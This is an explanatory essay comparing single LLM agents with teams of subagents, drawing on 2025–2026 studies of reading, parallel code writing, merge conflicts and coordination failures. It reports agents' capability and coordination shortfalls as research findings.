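By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to use fewer agents. Its *Building agents* (2026), by Diane Sarkis, recommends combining many subagents into one main agent that loads specialised instructions, or skills, when it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design frequently produced better results than either a team of subagents or a single enormous prompt, and often cost less and ran faster. One customer had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single service, which made responses slow and their tone hard to keep consistent.

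Sarkis complained that companies give each department its own subagent, so the software copies the organisation chart. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* that every hand-off between the agents is a summary that loses detail, and that each department tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result. One customer found a single agent roughly twice as fast. These are Anthropic's reports about unnamed customers, presumably ones whose systems had problems to fix, so they don't show how often subagents are a mistake.

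Anthropic keeps subagents under any of three conditions:

- a single agent's performance measurably declines because its context has become too full;
- several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards;
- a single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

The first condition is close to Cognition's argument for a separate reviewer, although Anthropic asks for a measured decline before adding the agent. The second describes Anthropic's research subagents fairly well.

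In all these cases, the context an agent needs depends on its job. A reviewer needs the change and access to the code, and may do better without the coder's reasons. A model that advises on a stuck task needs almost the whole history. A child agent needs its own assignment and any later decision that affects it. A safety lead needs to know the goal of the whole system, and also needs permission to act, which context cannot provide. Yan's 2025 principle of sharing full traces suits an agent that has to continue another agent's work, but it is a poor general rule.

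Selective sharing is difficult because someone has to know in advance what is relevant. *PACE* gives an example in which three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. One or two of the digits reveal nothing about the answer, so a lead agent that judged each digit separately would discard all three as irrelevant, even though together they determine it. Software has similar cases, where two harmless-looking choices cause a fault only in combination with a third. Letting an agent look up what it turns out to need is therefore safer than making it depend entirely on a summary that another agent wrote beforehand. Cognition's reviewer can look things up in the code, and Anthropic's single agent can do so among its skills.

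## Is dividing reading safer than dividing writing?

Chase expected parallel reading to be easier to manage than parallel writing, because conflicting changes do more harm than conflicting findings. Later experiments support the warning about writing, but groups of agents have also done worse than one agent on some reading tasks.

### Six kinds of task on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the simplest, several agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The second had a lead agent and subagents. In the third, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with messages between subagents. The study tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). All had the same tools, prompts and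 total computation, so a group could not score higher simply by using more tokens.

The table gives the single agents' average score on each benchmark and the relative change for the least and most successful kinds of group.

| Task | One agent's score | Change with several agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial research | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | -35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | -11% to +6% |
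| Software repair | 52% | -15% to -2% |
| Terminal tasks | 34% | -19% to +2% |
| Sequential planning | 57% | -70% to -39% |

Financial and web research both consist mostly of reading, but the simplest kind of group scored 57% higher than one agent on financial research and 35% lower on web research. A developer therefore can't tell whether dividing a task will help just from knowing that it is mostly reading.

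Financial questions divide naturally into parts. One agent can follow the news and regulation, another can read the company's official filings, and another can assess its operations, before a lead agent combines the findings. The web questions require information that is hard to find, and an agent probably needs the result of one search to choose the next one.

The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft, in which players turn materials into objects. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite on the crafting grid and made the wall. In a group, a lead agent assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the crafting agent needed the recipe before it could start, looking up the recipe took one step, and every agent could already see the inventory. The group used tokens on messages and had almost nothing to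 do in parallel.

Kim and colleagues concluded that this kind of dependency, where one step needs the result of another, matters more than complexity. The planning example fits that conclusion, but they based it partly on transcripts they examined after seeing the scores. Their numerical measure of complexity was supposed to reflect sequential dependency, but it gave financial research 0.41 and planning 0.42. It could not have predicted that groups would do best on financial research and worst on planning.

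In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues put more weight on a different predictor, the single agent's score. Once that passes about 45%, extra agents are unlikely to help. The threshold predicted correctly for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and terminal tasks. But it can't distinguish financial research from web research, because single agents scored below 45% on both (35% and 32%, respectively). A low score leaves room for improvement, but a group of agents can help only if parts of the task can be done separately.

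The experiment is a limited test of Chase's claim. Each configuration attempted only 20 software repairs and 20 terminal tasks, so any one score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. All the models date from 2025. The kinds of group differ in how agents communicate, not in whether they read or write, and the benchmarks differ in many ways besides reading and writing. Software repair is also a poor test of dividing a large writing job, because a repair often changes only a few lines in one place.

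### Two agents that each know half the task

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues tested parallel writing directly in *CooperBench* (January 2026). They wrote 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same codebase. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a version of the code that contains both, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Software then merged their changes, with a small model resolving trivial conflicts such as formatting, and the result had to pass the tests for both features.

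Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate.

A merge conflict typically means that two sets of changes affect the same lines. Agents can avoid one by agreeing to edit different lines, but their changes may still not work together. Suppose one agent changes how a program saves images while the other adds a backup to the same process. If they edit different lines, the changes merge, but the backup may still save images in the old format. Khatua and colleagues also found that agents' messages were often vague, late or wrong, and that agents broke their promises.

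Diyi Yang, the senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the bottleneck was social intelligence, not coding skill. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that each agent in a pair saw only its own feature, while the single agent saw both. A lead agent normally knows the whole task, so the result applies more to agents working for separate people than to subagents.

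In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two explanations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of requests to change the same codebase. In 50 pairs, the obvious solutions changed the same code in incompatible ways, although a single solution could satisfy both requests. In the other 35, the two pieces of code had to work together through a shared interface. The table shows the share of pairs for which the final code satisfied both requests.

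| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Shared interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Lead agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two parallel agents, best result with messages | 32% | 77% |
| Two parallel agents, each told the other's request | 56% | 83% |

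Telling each parallel agent about the other's request closed most of the gap, which supports Chase's claim about context. But the extra information worked partly by leading the agents to single-threaded writes, at least where their changes would have clashed. In 85% of the conversations about clashing requests, the agents chose an owner for the disputed code, and in 15% of conversations one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew. The informed agents also used 2.7 times as many price-weighted tokens as one agent doing both clashing requests.

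Without that information, messages often came too late. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, and many pairs agreed on names or on who would edit what. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

Agents working in turns cost about the same as agents working in parallel without knowing about each other, and did far better when their requests conflicted. But overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when the second agent could see the history of the first agent's edits. Transcripts suggest that agents compared those edits with their own request and took them for failed attempts. The history showed the edits but not the request behind them.

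The lead agent's 58% suggests that several agents can handle even clashing requests if one of them knows the whole task. But the lead agent may have run its subagents one after the other, so this result doesn't show that simultaneous writing is safe. With so few pairs, the small differences in the table could easily be chance, though the fall from 62% to 16% is too large to be easily explained that way. Average results fell similarly, from 60% to 19%, across six combinations of coding tools and open models. Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that needed coordination, so their figures don't show how often such clashes occur in ordinary work.

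### Subagents in current coding products

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested the more common arrangement, in which a lead agent decides whether to create subagents. They ran each of 354 tasks with subagents enabled and again with them disabled, for a total of 2,124 runs across three products: Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), Kimi Code (Kimi K3) and OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4).

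Turning on subagents reduced Claude Code's success rate on software repair from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex stayed at 71%. The results were better on LoopsBench, which consists of long programming projects. Claude Code rose from 7% to 21%, Codex rose from 21% to 25%, and Kimi Code stayed at 25%. Overall, subagents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens and usually made runs slower.

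Claude Code's gain on LoopsBench suggests that dependency alone doesn't determine whether dividing work helps, because the benchmark's projects consist of interdependent units of work. A large project can still contain plenty of work that agents can do separately, and a single agent may run out of time or context. But the sample had only 28 tasks, so the gain amounts to four more successes.

Li and colleagues then examined all 1,062 runs with subagents enabled and found 804 coordination failures. Concurrent writes were the largest group, making up 26.5% of all failures and 63% of Codex's. Most often, one agent overwrote a file meant to be part of the finished product. This supports Chase's warning, although separate working copies would prevent many of the overwrites.

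About 41% of the failures came from giving subagents too much work or from starting, stopping or using their work at the wrong time. These problems can affect subagents that read as well as those that write. In one Kimi Code run, 17 subagents investigated different behaviours of a program for highlighting log files. They divided the reading without any conflict, but the main agent waited for their reports before writing any code. Time ran out while it was still planning, and the result passed none of 785 tests.

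The third recent study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), used newer models to build whole programs. On one benchmark, the agents had only a written specification. On the other, ProgramBench, they could also run the program they were rebuilding, but not read its code. Each benchmark supplied 30 randomly chosen tasks with hidden tests.

On ProgramBench, allowing subagents raised the share of tests passed from 76.2% to 77.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 69.5% to 71.0% with GPT-6 Sol, and from 79.5% to 84.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Using subagents cost about three times as much in each case. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given only a specification, subagents raised its score from 67.7% to 70.6% at 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same setup differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of the GPT-6.1 Sol gain came from a single task. When Lyu and colleagues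 compared the setups at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

In a smaller test of Claude Opus 5.5, subagents raised its average from 90.7% to 95.5% on ten ProgramBench tasks but lowered it from 94.4% to 90.5% on ten tasks with only a specification.

Some of the benefit of subagents had little to do with dividing the writing. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points. A single agent gained 6.7 points when given one extra sentence of instructions, which was to study the original program's behaviour first and check its work against it before finishing. The extra instruction raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent already worked longer before stopping, and the gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points.

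So parallel writing with a lead agent no longer seems to ruin programs consistently. On ordinary tasks, it seems to improve them slightly, but at a high cost.

### Conflicts that merging does not detect

Separate working copies stop agents from overwriting one another, but they don't guarantee that the agents' work will fit together. Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run that rebuilt a Python library for handling files. One subagent wrote the code for file permissions and another wrote tests, but the lead agent had not given them a complete description of how the functions should behave.

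Computers often write a file's permissions as three digits. For example, 755 means the owner can read, change and run the file, while everyone else can only read and run it. The permissions code returned an integer, but the tests checked for a string such as "755". Python treats the integer 755 and the string "755" as different values, even though they look the same on a screen.

A merge tool would not flag the mismatch, because it compares lines of text and the two subagents had written in different files. Each file could also look correct on its own. The lead agent found the mismatch only when it ran the code and tests together and got nine failures, some from other disagreements about the functions. It then had to reconcile the two versions.

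Running the pieces together caught this mistake because the tests and the code made different assumptions. If one subagent had wrongly chosen an integer and written the tests to match, the tests would have passed. Tests that come from the specification or an existing program are a better safeguard.

Li and colleagues recorded 804 failures, of which only five were missing agreements of this kind. These were far more common in the shared-interface tasks that Mediratta and colleagues chose because they required such an agreement. In 53% of the failures there, the code merged without trouble but the two halves used different names, function inputs or data formats.

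In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) tried to merge pairs of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to real projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They used one pair from each project, and both pull requests in a pair had been open at the same time. Of 601 pairs from two instances of the same agent, 119 (19.8%) had textual conflicts. The rate was 41.7% for pairs from different agents, though that sample had only 115 pairs. The conflicts often went beyond a few lines, with one agent changing a file that the other had deleted, or both creating different versions of the same new file.

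These figures show that textual conflicts were common, but without a matching group of single agents, they can't show that parallel writing caused a worse result than one agent would have produced. Some pairs may have been rival attempts at the same job, and two pull requests can be open at the same time even if the agents worked on different days. Xu and colleagues also didn't build or run the merged programs, so a mismatch like the integer and the string would have counted as a clean merge.

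### Many agents writing one large codebase

The best counterexample to Chase's warning is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Nicholas Carlini for Anthropic, in which 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line compiler. It can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so the agents' pieces evidently fit together well enough for a demanding job.

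The agents used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. This makes parallel work much easier to check, because an agent can compile the same program with GCC and with the agents' own compiler and compare the results, without asking another agent what the right result is. The comparison settles many questions about the compiler's behaviour, though the agents still have to agree on how its internal parts connect. Most software has no such reference. This one success shows that parallel writing can work, but it doesn't show that 16 agents did better than one would have with the same budget.

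In their longest runs, which show more of what helps, Lyu and colleagues let a lead agent use up to 20 subagents. They told it to give each subagent a separate module, to have each one test its module against the original program, and never to let two write the same file. On delta, a program for displaying differences between files, the group using GPT-5.6 Sol finished 16 points above a single agent. The group had cost more than four times as much by the end, but it was also clearly ahead at equal cost. It spread its code over 22 files, while the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its code in one.

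The same method failed on solar, a compiler for the Solidity language, where the group finished 20 points lower. Many of the missing features had never worked, but the lead agent also broke some that had. It added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line in a Solidity program has. Its 27 later checks all used one-line programs, so none revealed the mistake. No subagent was writing at the time, which shows that even a single writer can do a lot of damage by changing code that everything else depends on.

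An extra run on Lua, a programming language, had a different problem. The lead agent wrote the core of the program that runs Lua code and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. A single agent passed 76 tests that the group failed, and 69 of them needed access to the core's call stack, its record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries had to use the call stack, but no agent had made it available to them. Dividing the work by library was reasonable, but the lead agent needed to define how the libraries would access the call stack before assigning them.
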